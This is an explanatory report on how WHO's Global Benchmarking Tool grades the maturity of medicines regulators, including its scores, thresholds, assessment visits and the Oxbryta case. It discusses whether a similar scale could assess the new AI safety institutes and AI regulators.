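# Measuring the institutional maturity of AI safety regulators and institutes

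## What is institutional maturity, and which bodies would be measured?

Institutional maturity is the degree to which an organisation works through stable procedures instead of improvising case by case. The idea comes from quality management. The World Health Organization (WHO) applies it to the national authorities that regulate medicines. Assessors gather evidence about a country's laws, staff, inspections, laboratories and safety monitoring, and place its system on a scale from 1 to 4. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test or supervise artificial intelligence (AI). Their legal powers differ widely. Whether a scale like WHO's could grade them depends on what such a scale measures and on what the bodies are for.

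### What a medicines regulator does

A national regulatory authority is the body legally responsible for a country's medicines, vaccines and other medical products. *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool* (Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues, 2020) calls these authorities the gatekeepers of the supply chain and describes eight functions. An authority oversees clinical trials to protect participants and prevent fraudulent data. It decides whether a product may go on sale (marketing authorisation). It licenses manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers, inspects them, and runs laboratory tests on products when needed. For vaccines and a few other products, it also releases each batch. It looks for fake and substandard products on the market and controls advertising. The eighth function, vigilance, is detecting, assessing and preventing harm from products already in use.

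The history of Oxbryta (voxelotor) illustrates several of these functions. The drug treats sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder in which abnormal haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, makes red blood cells rigid and crescent-shaped. Its main trial compared two doses with a placebo in 274 patients. After 24 weeks, haemoglobin had risen by more than 1 gram per decilitre in 51.1% of patients on the higher dose and 6.5% of those on placebo, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's decision notice (FDA, 2019). The agency granted accelerated approval on 25 November 2019, which lets a drug for a serious condition reach patients early based on its effect on a substitute measure, here haemoglobin, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The FDA added that continued approval might depend on further trials confirming the benefit. The European Union authorised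 the drug in February 2022.

In the later trials, more patients died on the drug than on placebo, according to EMA's *Oxbryta*, the European Medicines Agency's public file on the case. In a trial of patients at higher risk of stroke, eight children taking the drug died, compared with two on placebo. In a trial on leg ulcers, one patient on the drug died in the first 12 weeks and none on placebo; eight more died in the following 12 weeks, when every patient was taking it. The European Commission asked for a review in July 2024. On 26 September the agency's human medicines committee recommended suspending the drug as a precaution, after two studies of patient registries suggested more frequent attacks of severe pain. The same day, FDA (2024) told doctors to stop prescribing Oxbryta because its manufacturer, Pfizer, was withdrawing it voluntarily.

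The European review took another year. The final analysis of the registries did not confirm the increase in pain attacks, but the clinical trials showed more attacks and more deaths, which contradicted the trial behind the original authorisation. EMA reported that the committee could not explain the deaths, find a way to reduce the risk, or identify a group of patients for whom the drug was still worth taking. In October 2025 it concluded that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks. A medicine has to pass the same test to be authorised. The Commission made the suspension legally binding on 9 December 2025.

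### Inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes

An organisation's capacity is the legal powers, money, people, skills and equipment it has for its work. Its maturity is how dependably it uses them to do that work. A new agency with a generous budget can have high capacity but low maturity, and a small office with long-settled routines can have the opposite. Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues describe WHO's maturity levels as expressing how far a regulatory system has become stable, well-functioning and integrated.

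An assessor who wants to quantify any of this can look in four places. The AI examples below illustrate the same categories.

| | Meaning | In the Oxbryta case | For an AI safety body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Law, money, staff, equipment | The power to refuse or suspend a drug; scientists able to read trial data | A legal right to developers' information; engineers; computing power |
| Processes | How the work proceeds | The rules for accelerated approval; the procedure for a safety review | A written method for choosing and testing models |
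| Outputs | Work completed | An approval, a warning to doctors, a suspension | Models tested, incident reports handled, inspections done |
| Outcomes | Effects on the world, above all harm avoided | Deaths and pain attacks that did not happen | Accidents or attacks that did not happen |

WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool covers the first three rows. Its manual, WHO (2023), states that the tool assesses inputs, processes and "intended outputs". The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that studies economic policy, also includes outcomes in its reviews of economic regulators, but its reviewers check whether the regulator systematically measures the effects of its own decisions. Under the OECD's underlying framework, performance indicators should cover how well a regulator uses its inputs, the quality of its processes, its outputs, and some direct outcomes that reviewers can attribute to its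 interventions. Wider outcomes serve as a "watchtower" to show where problems lie, and do not count for or against the regulator.

Oxbryta shows why attribution is hard. The two agencies have a respectable record on inputs, processes and outputs: a controlled trial, a lawful approval with a warning attached, follow-up studies, a review and a suspension. The outcome is much harder to assess, because nobody knows how many deaths the withdrawal prevented, and the decision to withdraw was Pfizer's. One assessor could count the episode as a success of vigilance, and another could use the same facts to count it as a failure of authorisation. A high grade on WHO's scale is therefore direct evidence of how a regulator works and only indirect evidence that patients are safer. This is a concern about validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure.

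### Where the maturity levels came from

The levels originated outside medicine. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 9004, a document on how an organisation can achieve lasting success. ISO (2018) says the current edition applies to any organisation, whatever its size, type or activity, and includes a self-assessment tool. In the 2009 edition, according to The Auditor, a publication for quality professionals, an organisation rated itself from 1 to 5 on each element of its management. Its handling of communication, for instance, could range from reactive and sporadic to proactive, planned and consistent.

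WHO adapted the scheme to four levels, and its manual pairs each with a phrase from the ISO standard:

- Level 1: some elements of a regulatory system exist ("no formal approach").
- Level 2: an evolving system partially performs the essential functions ("reactive approach").
- Level 3: the system is stable, well-functioning and integrated ("stable formal system approach").
- Level 4: the system performs at an advanced level and improves continuously ("continual improvement emphasized").

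Level 3 is the target for most countries. A country's level depends on several hundred small requirements, and its weakest function determines its overall level. European medicines agencies had already been using maturity levels in their own benchmarking since 2004.

Because the scale has a generic origin, nothing in its four descriptions is specific to medicines, and it could in principle be used for AI regulators too. But a standard that fits any organisation provides very little evidence about whether a particular organisation's methods work, since an agency could apply a poor test consistently. In medicines, the detailed requirements underneath the levels have to address whether the methods work, and an AI version would need its own requirements.

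WHO began assessing regulators in 1997, well before it had maturity levels, using a set of indicators for vaccine regulation. Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues write that the aim was to ensure that vaccines met proper standards both in the country that made them and in the countries that received them. A country that imports a vaccine depends on a regulator abroad. According to the Pan American Health Organization's page *The WHO global benchmarking tool (GBT)*, authorities that performed at a high level in regulating vaccines were recognised as "functional". This recognition mattered in practice because WHO's prequalification programme, which vets products for international purchase, accepts a vaccine only if the authority overseeing it works at an acceptable level.

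WHO later extended the programme to medicines, blood products and medical devices. Meanwhile, PAHO and agencies outside the United Nations built their own tools. The tools' requirements largely overlapped, which confused the authorities that had to respond to them and added to their work. In 2013 WHO started to merge the tools.

The political mandate came a year later, on 24 May 2014, when the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted resolution 67.20 on strengthening regulatory systems. The Assembly urged countries to evaluate their own systems, "as appropriate and voluntarily", as a first step towards plans for improvement, and to collect data on performance (WHO, 2014). It also asked the Director-General to keep evaluating national systems for countries that request it. WHO then consulted regulators from dozens of countries. It field-tested the merged tool in 2018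 and first used the current version in Ghana and El Salvador in the spring of 2019. Including assessments made with the earlier tools, WHO has benchmarked the systems of more than 150 countries.

It took 22 years to get from the first vaccine indicators to the present tool. WHO had already published guidelines in 1992 and 1995 for the authorities that regulate biological products, so assessors had written standards to measure against from the start. Participation has stayed voluntary, and the main use of an assessment is to draw up an institutional development plan, which lists corrective actions for the country concerned.

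### AI safety institutes and AI regulators

Here, "AI safety body" means any government organisation charged with testing for, supervising or advising on the risks of AI. The term covers AI safety institutes and AI regulators. An institute tests models, does research and gives advice, usually without power to compel or punish anyone. A regulator has legal power to enforce rules on the companies that develop or use AI.

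The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces what followed. Japan, Singapore and the European Union, with its AI Office, joined them in early 2024, and Canada and South Korea announced plans. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of institutes. Its initial members, nine countries and the European Union, arranged to meet for the first time in San Francisco that November. In 2025 the British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

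According to CSIS, governments rushed to create these institutes because they wanted their own technical expertise while AI was developing fast and the science of testing it had many open questions. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds three features common to the British, American and Japanese institutes. They are technical bodies within government, their mandate is the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general, and they have no regulatory powers. Their central activity is safety evaluation, which tests what a model can do in areas such as cyberattacks or the misuse of biology and chemistry. They also do research, help write standards and guidelines, and bring governments, companies and academics together.

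The EU AI Office belongs to the same network, but it is mainly a regulator, with a safety unit that does work like an institute's. It can request information from AI model providers and apply sanctions to enforce the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site. The American institute, by contrast, got access to models before release because developers agreed to give it. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in 2024 that all the leading developers had made such commitments. Unlike those developers, Global Blood Therapeutics had no choice, because it could not sell its drug Oxbryta without the FDA's approval.

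Confusing regulators with institutes would make any grading misleading. An AI safety institute assessed with a checklist made for medicines regulators would fail every item on licensing, compulsory inspection and penalties, and the low mark would reflect lawmakers' decision about what the institute is for. An AI regulator could get full marks for its legal powers but have no staff who can test a model.

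WHO faced a similar difficulty in regulating medicines, where countries often divide the work among several organisations. It chose to grade the national regulatory system as a whole, meaning its institutions, processes, rules and resources. According to WHO, a divided system's performance depends largely on whether its parts communicate and whether the law defines their mandates clearly. The same approach would suit a country in which an institute tests models and a regulator enforces the rules. It fits less well where a country has an institute but no regulator, since much of the system to be graded would not exist.

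### Why anyone would want to compare them

For governments, the case resembles the one for vaccines in 1997. People use AI models far from the country that built them, and not every government can afford to test the latest ones. *AI Safety Institutes* suggests that countries might divide the testing among themselves by region or subject. That would require reliance, in which an authority gives significant weight to another's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. A government would want to know how good the other body is before relying on it. The post also lists unequal technical capacity, different legal mandates, and different degrees of access to the models as obstacles, all of which an assessment could reveal. A government could also use an assessment to find its own weak points, as WHO's member states do.

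Developers have an interest in fewer, better tests. CSIS warns that proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions is inefficient and often too expensive. Some companies have also wanted a stronger American institute. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others asked Congress to give it a basis in law. An earlier industry letter argued that the institute could help smaller firms, which cannot do thorough testing themselves.

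The public also has a reason to want these bodies measured, since it may one day rely on their ratings. CSIS imagines institutes eventually rating AI models as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration rates cars, whose crash-test ratings buyers can look up for free. The reliability of such ratings would depend on the organisation that produced them. IAPS reports that some analysts already worry that the institutes' close and productive relationship with industry could affect their impartiality, and people outside government and the companies have little means of checking whether it does.

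## How does the WHO turn evidence about a medicines regulator into a level?

The Global Benchmarking Tool is a checklist of 268 requirements. Assessors score how fully a country meets each one, and software applies a counting rule to the scores to produce a level for each part of the regulatory system and one for the whole. Anyone with the scores could repeat the calculation by hand, so any disagreement about a level must be about the scores or which requirements applied.

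### What the tool contains

Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues describe the tool as having four layers. The top layer contains the eight functions of a medicines regulator, such as inspection and vigilance, and a ninth component, the national regulatory system. This component covers what the functions share, including the authority's legal basis, organisation, planning and resources, and assessors grade it the same way as a function. Each of the nine parts is divided into indicators, and each indicator into sub-indicators, the smallest requirements that assessors score. The bottom layer has a fact sheet for each sub-indicator, with instructions for the assessor. According to WHO, the tool is 350 pages long.

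WHO also sorts the indicators into nine categories that cut across the functions:

- legal provisions, regulations and guidelines
- organisation and governance
- policy and strategic planning
- leadership and crisis management
- transparency, accountability and communication
- quality and risk management
- regulatory process
- resources, meaning staff, money, equipment and information systems
- monitoring of progress and impact

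An analyst can use the categories to compare, say, resources in inspection with resources in laboratory testing. They have no effect on the level.

Every sub-indicator belongs to one maturity level. Slides that WHO presented in 2022 give the distribution:

| Part of the system | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulatory system | 4 | 7 | 27 | 22 | 60 |
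| Marketing authorisation | 6 | 2 | 23 | 4 | 35 |
| Vigilance | 5 | 3 | 14 | 4 | 26 |
| Market surveillance and control | 3 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 27 |
| Licensing of establishments | 2 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 19 |
| Inspection | 3 | 2 | 13 | 8 | 26 |
| Laboratory testing | 2 | 2 | 18 | 6 | 28 |
| Clinical trials oversight | 2 | 8 | 17 | 3 | 30 |
| Lot release | 1 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 17 |
| Total | 28 | 32 | 151 | 57 | 268 |

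The slides list totals of 152 for level 3 and 56 for level 4, but the figures for the separate parts add up to 151 and 57. The grand total is 268 either way.

That count is still current for medicines and vaccines. WHO lists Revision VI, version 1, published in November 2018, as the latest release, and under its naming rules any change to the functions, indicators or sub-indicators would produce a new revision number. WHO still grades countries with the tool, and its *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs) operating at maturity level 3 (ML3)* (2026) is dated 24 August 2026. Versions of the tool for other products have different counts. WHO says the one for blood products has ten functions.

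More than half of the sub-indicators are at level 3. A country must meet 60 sub-indicators, with a small allowance, to reach level 2, and then most of another 151 to reach level 3. *WHO Global Benchmarking Tool* (Reddy, 2023), a set of training slides for regulators by an official at India's central drug regulator, describes the order in which the requirements build up. Laws and regulations come first, then guidelines, processes and resources, and finally computerised procedures and continuous improvement, such as performance indicators.

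The tool does not weight sub-indicators within a level. *WHO Global Benchmarking Tool*, a set of slides by Ward (2019), shows that WHO once also divided sub-indicators into critical and non-critical ones, but the 2023 manual has no such division. WHO now indicates a requirement's importance only by the level it assigns to it.

### A fact sheet in full: independence from industry and procurement

The manual reproduces one complete fact sheet, for sub-indicator RS02.04, which belongs to the national regulatory system, under the indicator for effective organisation and good governance. The sub-indicator requires the authority to be independent of researchers, manufacturers, distributors and wholesalers, and of the system that buys medicines for the country. It is a level 2 requirement and applies to medicines, vaccines, blood products and medical devices.

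WHO explains in the sheet's statement of objectives that an authority cannot be impartial if it takes part in an activity it regulates or answers to an institution that does. In some countries the authority used to manufacture vaccines, which made it "judge and party" in its own decisions. Procurement creates a similar conflict, since a ministry that has to keep hospitals supplied has an interest in seeing a product approved.

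The assessor must find documented evidence that the authority is independent, and the sheet gives three examples of what this means. A manufacturer's laboratory must not do the authority's quality testing. Experts who represent institutions with an interest in selling medical products should not sit on decision-making bodies or influence them. If the health ministry buys the country's medicines, the authority must be able to document that its decisions are independent of the purchasing office.

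The assessor then makes two checks. One is whether the authority's assigned duties include research, manufacture or distribution. The other is where the authority stands in the government hierarchy, and whether that position leaves it independent of the people who do those things. The sheet lists the evidence to request:

- an organisation chart of the national regulatory system
- a working organisation chart of the authority
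- documents that define the mission and functions of each organisation in the system

Four WHO publications, dated from 1992 to 2001, support the requirement. The sheet also classes it as an input.

The rating scale has four scores. Independence is scored "not implemented" if there is no evidence that the authority is independent, and "ongoing implementation" if there is still no such evidence but the country has taken demonstrable steps towards independence. It is scored "partially implemented" if there is evidence of some steps to establish independence but the authority is not yet independent. A score of "implemented" requires documented evidence that the authority is independent.

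A closing section covers difficult cases. Authorities often do scientific research, and WHO does not penalise them for it unless it creates a conflict of interest with their duty to regulate, in which case the score is "not implemented". If a manufacturer is part of the national regulatory system, the assessor must take that into account. The requirement cannot be waived as "not applicable" for any country.

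The fact sheet makes a vague ideal specific enough that two people could check it separately using the same documents. PAHO's *New revision of WHO Global Benchmarking Tool (GBT)* describes consistent rating as one of the fact sheets' purposes. The evidence is still limited for a subject like independence. An organisation chart can show that the authority does not report to the purchasing office, but not whether officials in that office pressured it over a particular drug.

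Much of RS02.04 would carry over to AI. An assessor could examine whether the people who evaluate models are independent of the companies that built the models and of government departments that want to buy them. The references would be harder to replace, because each requirement in an AI version would need published guidance of similar standing behind it.

### Scores

The manual also sets out a general scale for all sub-indicators:

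| Score | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Not implemented | 0 | No evidence of any implementation |
| Ongoing implementation | 0.25 | Some steps taken, or some components in place |
| Partially implemented | 0.75 | Fully in place, but only recently, with little record of consistent use |
| Fully implemented | 1 | Fully in place and used consistently over time |
| Not applicable | None | Removed from the calculation |

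On this scale, "partially implemented" misleadingly describes a requirement that the authority meets completely but has not met for long. New organisations, including most AI safety bodies, would therefore have trouble scoring 1 on anything that needs a track record, however good their procedures are.

The general scale also conflicts with the fact sheet for RS02.04, which applies "partially implemented" to an authority that is not yet independent. An assessor who followed the sheet would give 0.75 to a country that should get 0.25 under the general definition. The sheet also makes it hard to tell "ongoing" from "partial", since both describe a country that has taken steps but not finished.

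The thresholds for each level count how many sub-indicators have each score. They treat "ongoing" and "partial" implementation alike and don't use the values 0.25 and 0.75. The final level therefore depends mainly on how many sub-indicators are not started, under way or fully implemented.

A score of "not applicable" works differently, because it reduces the number of sub-indicators that count. Inspection, for example, has 13 sub-indicators at level 3, and a country must fully implement 90% of them, which means 12. If the country makes no medicines, carries out no inspections abroad, and can show that three of the 13 do not apply to it, it needs only nine of the remaining ten. To prevent abuse, WHO permits this score only where the fact sheet allows it, and the authority must explain why leaving the requirement out does no harm.

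### Thresholds

For a function to reach a given level, the scores must satisfy these conditions:

| Level | Must be fully implemented | May be ongoing or partial | May be not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No minimum | Any number | Any number |
| 2 | 95% of levels 1 and 2 combined | 5% of levels 1 and 2 combined | None |
| 3 | All of levels 1 and 2, and 90% of level 3 | 10% of level 3 | None |
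| 4 | All of levels 1, 2 and 3, and 80% of level 4 | 20% of level 4 | None |

The last column applies to requirements up to the level in question, so a country can reach level 3 without having begun any level 4 requirements. No function can score below level 1, so level 1 includes countries that have almost nothing in place.

WHO illustrates the rules with the national regulatory system, which has 4, 7, 27 and 22 sub-indicators at levels 1 to 4. If a country has not begun one of the 11 sub-indicators in the first two levels, this part of its system is at level 1. If it has begun that one and fully implemented the other ten, this part reaches level 2. The 5% allowance comes to 0.55 of the 11 sub-indicators, but WHO rounds any allowance below one up to one.

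For level 3, a country must fully implement all 11, along with 90% of the 27 sub-indicators at level 3. The manual mistakenly gives the remaining 10% as 2.2 sub-indicators, which it rounds to two. The figure 2.2 is 10% of 22, the number of sub-indicators at level 4, whereas 10% of 27 is 2.7. Two is still the right allowance if the 90% is a true minimum. With two unfinished, the country would have fully implemented 92.6% of the 27. Rounding 2.7 to three would lower that to 88.9%.

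The manual does not extend the example to level 4, but the table gives the rule. The country would have to fully implement all 38 sub-indicators at levels 1 to 3, so the two unfinished ones would no longer be acceptable. It would also need at least 18 of the 22 at level 4, with work under way on the rest.

The explanatory notes are stricter than the table in two places. According to the first note, a function cannot reach level 2 or above unless every sub-indicator from the lower levels is fully implemented. The table allows a function to reach level 2 with one level 1 requirement unfinished. WHO's example for marketing authorisation follows the table, since one of the eight sub-indicators at levels 1 and 2 may be "ongoing", at either level. Another note adds a condition for an overall level 3 that is not in the table. The country must have a roadmap for completing the last 10% of the level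 3 requirements within one year.

WHO also limits exceptions across the whole system. In each of the nine parts, 5% of the requirements at levels 1 and 2 comes to less than one requirement, so rounding up would allow one exception per part, or nine in total. WHO allows the rounding only if the exceptions stay within 5% overall. The nine parts have 60 such requirements in total, so the limit is three. (In its worked example, WHO writes "less than 5%", which would make the limit two.) The software applies the rules automatically, so assessors do not have to resolve these discrepancies, but an organisation that copied the method from the manual would have to.

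### The lowest-level rule

A country's overall level is the level of its weakest assessed function, so one with a single function at level 2 and the rest at level 3 is at level 2.

Together with the thresholds, this means that a country could fully implement 267 of the 268 sub-indicators and still be at level 1, if it had not begun the remaining one and that one belonged to level 1 or 2, such as RS02.04. Another country could reach level 3 with only 200 fully implemented, about 75% of the total. It would need all 60 at levels 1 and 2 and 140 of the 151 at level 3, with the other 11 under way, but it would not need to have started any at level 4.

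The argument for the rule is that regulatory functions cannot make up for each other. A country that examines new drugs carefully but cannot tell when they harm patients has a serious gap, which an average would hide. The drawback is that the overall level gives very little information about the rest of the system. The levels of the separate functions are more informative, and WHO's official letters list them alongside the overall level.

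The rule also makes the first step on a neglected requirement unusually valuable. A country with no evidence of independence under RS02.04 stays at level 1. Once it has taken "demonstrable steps", it can reach level 2 if it satisfies the other conditions for that level, even though its regulator is no more independent than before. To reach level 3, it must fully implement every level 2 requirement.

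WHO knows that a single low number can discourage people, so during a self-assessment the responsible WHO officer may decide not to tell the authority its overall level, particularly if the system is weak. After a formal assessment, WHO always tells the authority its overall level.

A level also depends on which functions the assessors examined. Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues report that in 2018 assessors examined Tanzania on 251 sub-indicators, leaving out the 17 for lot release because the assessment covered only medicines and imported vaccines. Such adjustments are reasonable, since a country should not lose marks for work it does not need to do. But an excluded function cannot lower the level, so a comparison of two countries is fair only if their assessments covered the same functions. WHO requires its staff and the country to agree on any adjustment well in advance.

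### From self-assessment to the team's visit

Benchmarking begins when a country requests it. According to WHO, governments usually want either a detailed picture of their system's strengths and weaknesses or official recognition. The recognition can be of level 3 or as a WHO-Listed Authority, a regulator that WHO publicly lists after benchmarking it and further evaluating its performance. WHO may first send staff on an introductory visit to establish which institution does what and whether the government is committed to the process.

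The authority then assesses itself. Staff in each department score the sub-indicators that concern them, justify each score, upload the supporting documents and propose corrective actions. WHO sometimes runs a workshop to help. It assisted Senegal on site in September 2025 and Bhutan online that November, both with the medical-device version of the tool (WHO, 2026).

Next, WHO or an expert acting on its behalf checks that the self-assessment covers every relevant function, that the scores look justified and that the documents support them. The reviewer and the authority also agree on which requirements do not apply. WHO wants this settled before the visit because the discussion can take a long time and the outcome can change the level.

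Before the visit, WHO may also ask the authority for 56 figures, including its annual budget, its staff size, and the numbers of inspections, safety alerts and batch recalls in the past year. The authority does not have to supply them, and they do not affect its level. One reason to leave them out is that a large number of recalls could mean either a vigilant authority or a country with bad factories. But without them, two authorities at the same level can differ greatly in how much work they do.

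A WHO team leader heads the visiting team, which consists of WHO staff and experts from other countries' regulators. Team members must complete training before they take part. WHO offers assessors an online course of about three and a half hours. The course is one of several measures WHO introduced after people consulted on the tool called for more consistent and reliable benchmarking.

WHO's standard visit lasts five days. On the first morning, the authority's staff give a ten-minute talk on each function. The assessors then divide into groups, each responsible for one or more functions, and spend the rest of the first three days reading documents and interviewing staff. On the fourth day they agree on their findings, draft the report and present preliminary results to the authority's senior managers. They present the final findings on the fifth afternoon. The formal assessment of Singapore's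 medical device regulation also lasted five days, from Monday 9 to Friday 13 February 2026.

The interviews last less than three days, which is short for up to 268 sub-indicators. This is workable because the assessors have already studied the authority's own scores and documents, which it must supply at least 14 days ahead. They can ask for more documents during the visit, and every score needs documentary support. Much of the evidence is still material that the authority selected, but WHO can supplement it by watching inspectors at work or visiting sites where vigilance is carried out.

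Scores are partly negotiated. The assessors first agree among themselves, and the team leader decides if they cannot. They then discuss the scores with the authority's staff, who may persuade them to make changes. If the two sides still disagree, the team explains why it will not change the score. WHO admits in the manual that some sub-indicators "may not be sensitive enough" to produce an accurate finding and that an authority could easily challenge them.

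The authority has 20 working days to comment on the draft report. It may send new evidence, including evidence that it has closed a gap since the visit, and WHO may revise the results in response. The published level can therefore reflect a somewhat better system than the one the assessors saw. The final report is due within 180 days of the visit.

### Development plans and reassessment

The assessors must propose at least one corrective action for every sub-indicator that is not fully implemented. These actions go into the institutional development plan, which lists each action's deadline, responsible officer, required outside help, approximate cost and possible funding sources. The plan normally covers two to three years.

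The most practical feature of the design is that it links scores to actions. For example, a regulator that sits inside the ministry department that buys medicines would score poorly on RS02.04, and the plan might include a legal change to separate the two, with a date and the name of the official in charge. The overall level may reveal little about such a problem, but the plan has to address it. The regulator owns the plan and is responsible for carrying it out, although WHO expects most countries to need support, such as training, consultants, partnerships with a stronger regulator or temporary placements in one.

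Tanzania went through the cycle quickly. In the first half of 2018, WHO helped the authorities on the mainland and in Zanzibar assess themselves, carried out a formal evaluation and required changes. The mainland authority met all the level 3 indicators in the last assessment. That December, Tanzania became the first African country confirmed at that level, according to Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues.

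WHO staff may return at any time to check progress and update the plan. A country whose level serves as official recognition must also repeat the assessment, typically after three to seven years. WHO sets the interval according to risk and sometimes reassesses from documents alone. A new law, a reorganisation or an incident that casts doubt on the system should prompt an earlier review.

An interval of three to seven years between reviews suits organisations that change slowly. AI safety bodies have so far changed faster. The British and American institutes, for example, both took new names within two years. For such bodies, the early reviews that WHO treats as exceptions might have to become routine.

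## How are staffing, legal powers, inspection and vigilance judged?

Assessors judge staffing, legal powers, inspection and vigilance mostly from documents. This works well for legal powers, because a regulator has a power if a law grants it, but less well for staffing, because a list of names and degrees does not show who could spot a falsified trial record. WHO supplements the documents with figures, a competence framework and visits in which assessors watch regulators at work, but none of these is a fixed part of every assessment.

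In the Global Benchmarking Tool, inspection and vigilance are functions with their own sub-indicators, while requirements for staffing and legal powers run through every part of the tool. Inspection, for example, has requirements about its own legal basis and staff. Shabani, Kayitare and colleagues (2022), in *The capacity of young national medicine regulatory authorities to ensure the quality*, applied the tool to Rwanda and published the number of requirements in each category, leaving out lot release. The table shows these numbers with some of the documents WHO asks for and the optional figures relevant to each subject. The rows overlap because a requirement about inspectors' training, for example, belongs to both staffing and inspection.

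| Subject | Requirements, out of 251 | Documents | Optional figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, money and equipment | 42 | Staff lists with titles and qualifications; training programmes | Annual budget; full-time staff; staff with postgraduate degrees |
| Legal powers | 59 | The act that created the authority; laws on enforcement and financing | Fines, suspensions, closures and product withdrawals |
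| Inspection | 26 | Operating procedures; performance targets; workload | Inspections and full-time inspectors, by type |
| Vigilance | 26 | Operating procedures; formal links between the institutions involved | Reports of harm; safety alerts; actions taken |

### Staffing and money

In the introduction to its fact sheets on the national regulatory system, WHO (2019) describes the goal as "independent and competent oversight of medical products". Assessors ask each institution for an organisation chart and a list of its staff, with their titles and qualifications. They also ask what training took place, how many people attended, and whether anyone assessed its effect. If the authority uses outside experts, it has to list them and their qualifications too.

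The same list of documents includes workload figures, which assessors need to judge whether an authority has enough staff. Twenty inspectors may be plenty for a country that imports nearly all its medicines but far too few for one with hundreds of factories.

Staff competence is harder to establish. WHO acknowledges in its manual that the tool requires staff to have the competences their duties call for, but generally does not define those competences or test them directly. Assessors mostly infer competence from the authority's work. In 2021 they did this for Singapore's regulator, the Health Sciences Authority (HSA), by reading selected case files and its training and competency records, according to *From benchmarking to global leadership* (Toh, Lim and colleagues, 2026). HSA staff wrote the article, so this is the regulator's own account.

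A specialist from another country's regulator who reads a case file will probably notice if reviewers missed an obvious flaw in a trial or never explained why they accepted a borderline result. But a file is usually the work of several people, sometimes including outside experts, so it does not show how many of the staff could do the same work again, or what would happen if the best of them left. An assessor of an AI safety body would have the same difficulty judging its engineers.

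WHO's Global Competency Framework for Regulators of Medical Products addresses part of this problem. It lists the knowledge, skills and attitudes that particular jobs require. WHO wants the list to be internationally accepted, and each authority can adapt it to its own organisation. The authority can then compare its staff with the list and include the training they need in its institutional development plan. WHO describes the framework as a complement to the benchmarking tool. It helps an authority identify gaps in its staff's abilities but does not produce a score.

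Nine of the 56 optional figures in the manual's Annex 5 count people: staff at the central authority and at its other offices, staff with postgraduate education, assessors of medical products, three types of inspector, and the laboratory's total staff and its analysts. An assessor could divide the year's applications by the number of product assessors, or factory inspections by the number of factory inspectors, to roughly estimate each person's workload. The annex doesn't count the people who work on vigilance or review clinical trials, so their workload can't be estimated this way.

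Some of the figures are also less informative than they look. The optional figure WHO requests for decisions on new medicines, generic medicines and vaccines is the maximum number of days that the authority's rules allow, not the number it actually takes. In Rwanda, the guidelines gave the authority nine months to register a medicine, so the figure would have been nine months even though Shabani and colleagues found that registration could take longer.

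WHO asks for the authority's total annual budget, which is optional, and for the laws that govern its funding. Rwanda's law, for example, lets the regulator set a tariff for its services. Such fees can make an authority less dependent on the treasury but more dependent on the companies it regulates. The fact sheet on independence from industry, RS02.04, covers ownership, hierarchy and conflicts of interest but does not mention fees.

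The assessment also takes up staff time. HSA shared nearly 1,000 documents with WHO. About 50 staff spent around 11,000 hours (some 220 each) over at least 11 months preparing them, refining procedures and answering questions. Toh and colleagues acknowledge that the emphasis on documentation can burden authorities with fewer resources. An understaffed regulator may therefore score badly partly because it has too few people to assemble the evidence.

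### Legal powers

To judge legal powers, assessors read the act that established the authority and the laws, decrees and regulations under which it works. WHO asks for the provisions on enforcement in particular. In its fact sheets on licensing, WHO (2019) expects the authority to have the power to issue, suspend or revoke licences for facilities throughout the supply chain. The legal basis must be published and easy to obtain. A facility's licence must depend on its compliance with good practices, which are the technical rules for making, storing and distributing medicines.

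Rwanda's law gives an idea of the full set of powers. It allows the regulator to:

- write regulations and guidelines
- grant, suspend or withdraw authorisation
- seize or confiscate products that break the law
- impose administrative sanctions

Shabani and colleagues found 55 of the 59 legal requirements (93%) fully implemented, the highest share in any of the tool's nine categories. The authority was less than four years old when they collected their data. A parliament can grant powers in a single act, but hiring and training people to use them takes years.

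Inspectors also need access to business premises. Rwanda's licensing rules help because the regulator must confirm by inspection that a business complies with good practices before granting or renewing its licence or approving a substantial change. A manufacturer or wholesaler that refused the inspection would have no licence to operate. The rules do not cover sellers who never apply for a licence, so the power to seize products matters more for them.

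Recalls involve both law and procedure. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, WHO's guidance says that inspectorates (the parts of regulators that carry out inspections) should have procedures for quality, safety or efficacy problems that may lead to a recall. They should also keep records of recalls and, where applicable, run a rapid alert system. In its optional figures, WHO separates batches that the manufacturer recalled from measures that the regulator took, such as withdrawals, cancelled registrations, fines and closures. The distinction is useful because a company may act voluntarily, as Pfizer did with Oxbryta, and a voluntary recall doesn't show that the regulator could have forced one.

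The figures on fines and closures are the manual's closest measure of how often a regulator uses its powers. Like recall numbers, they are hard to interpret without the inspection files, because an authority that closed no factories may be afraid of a powerful local industry.

### Inspection

WHO distinguishes several kinds of inspection. Inspectors check factories against good manufacturing practice, warehouses and transport against good distribution practice, and clinical trials against good clinical practice. Eight of the 26 inspection requirements are at level 4. Only the national regulatory system has more requirements at that level, with 22.

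WHO requires the tool to comply with current WHO guidelines, which supply the technical standard. One of these guidelines describes what an inspectorate's quality management system should contain. Such a system is the set of procedures, records and internal checks that keep an organisation's work consistent. WHO considers a common standard essential for inspectorates in different countries to trust and recognise each other's work.

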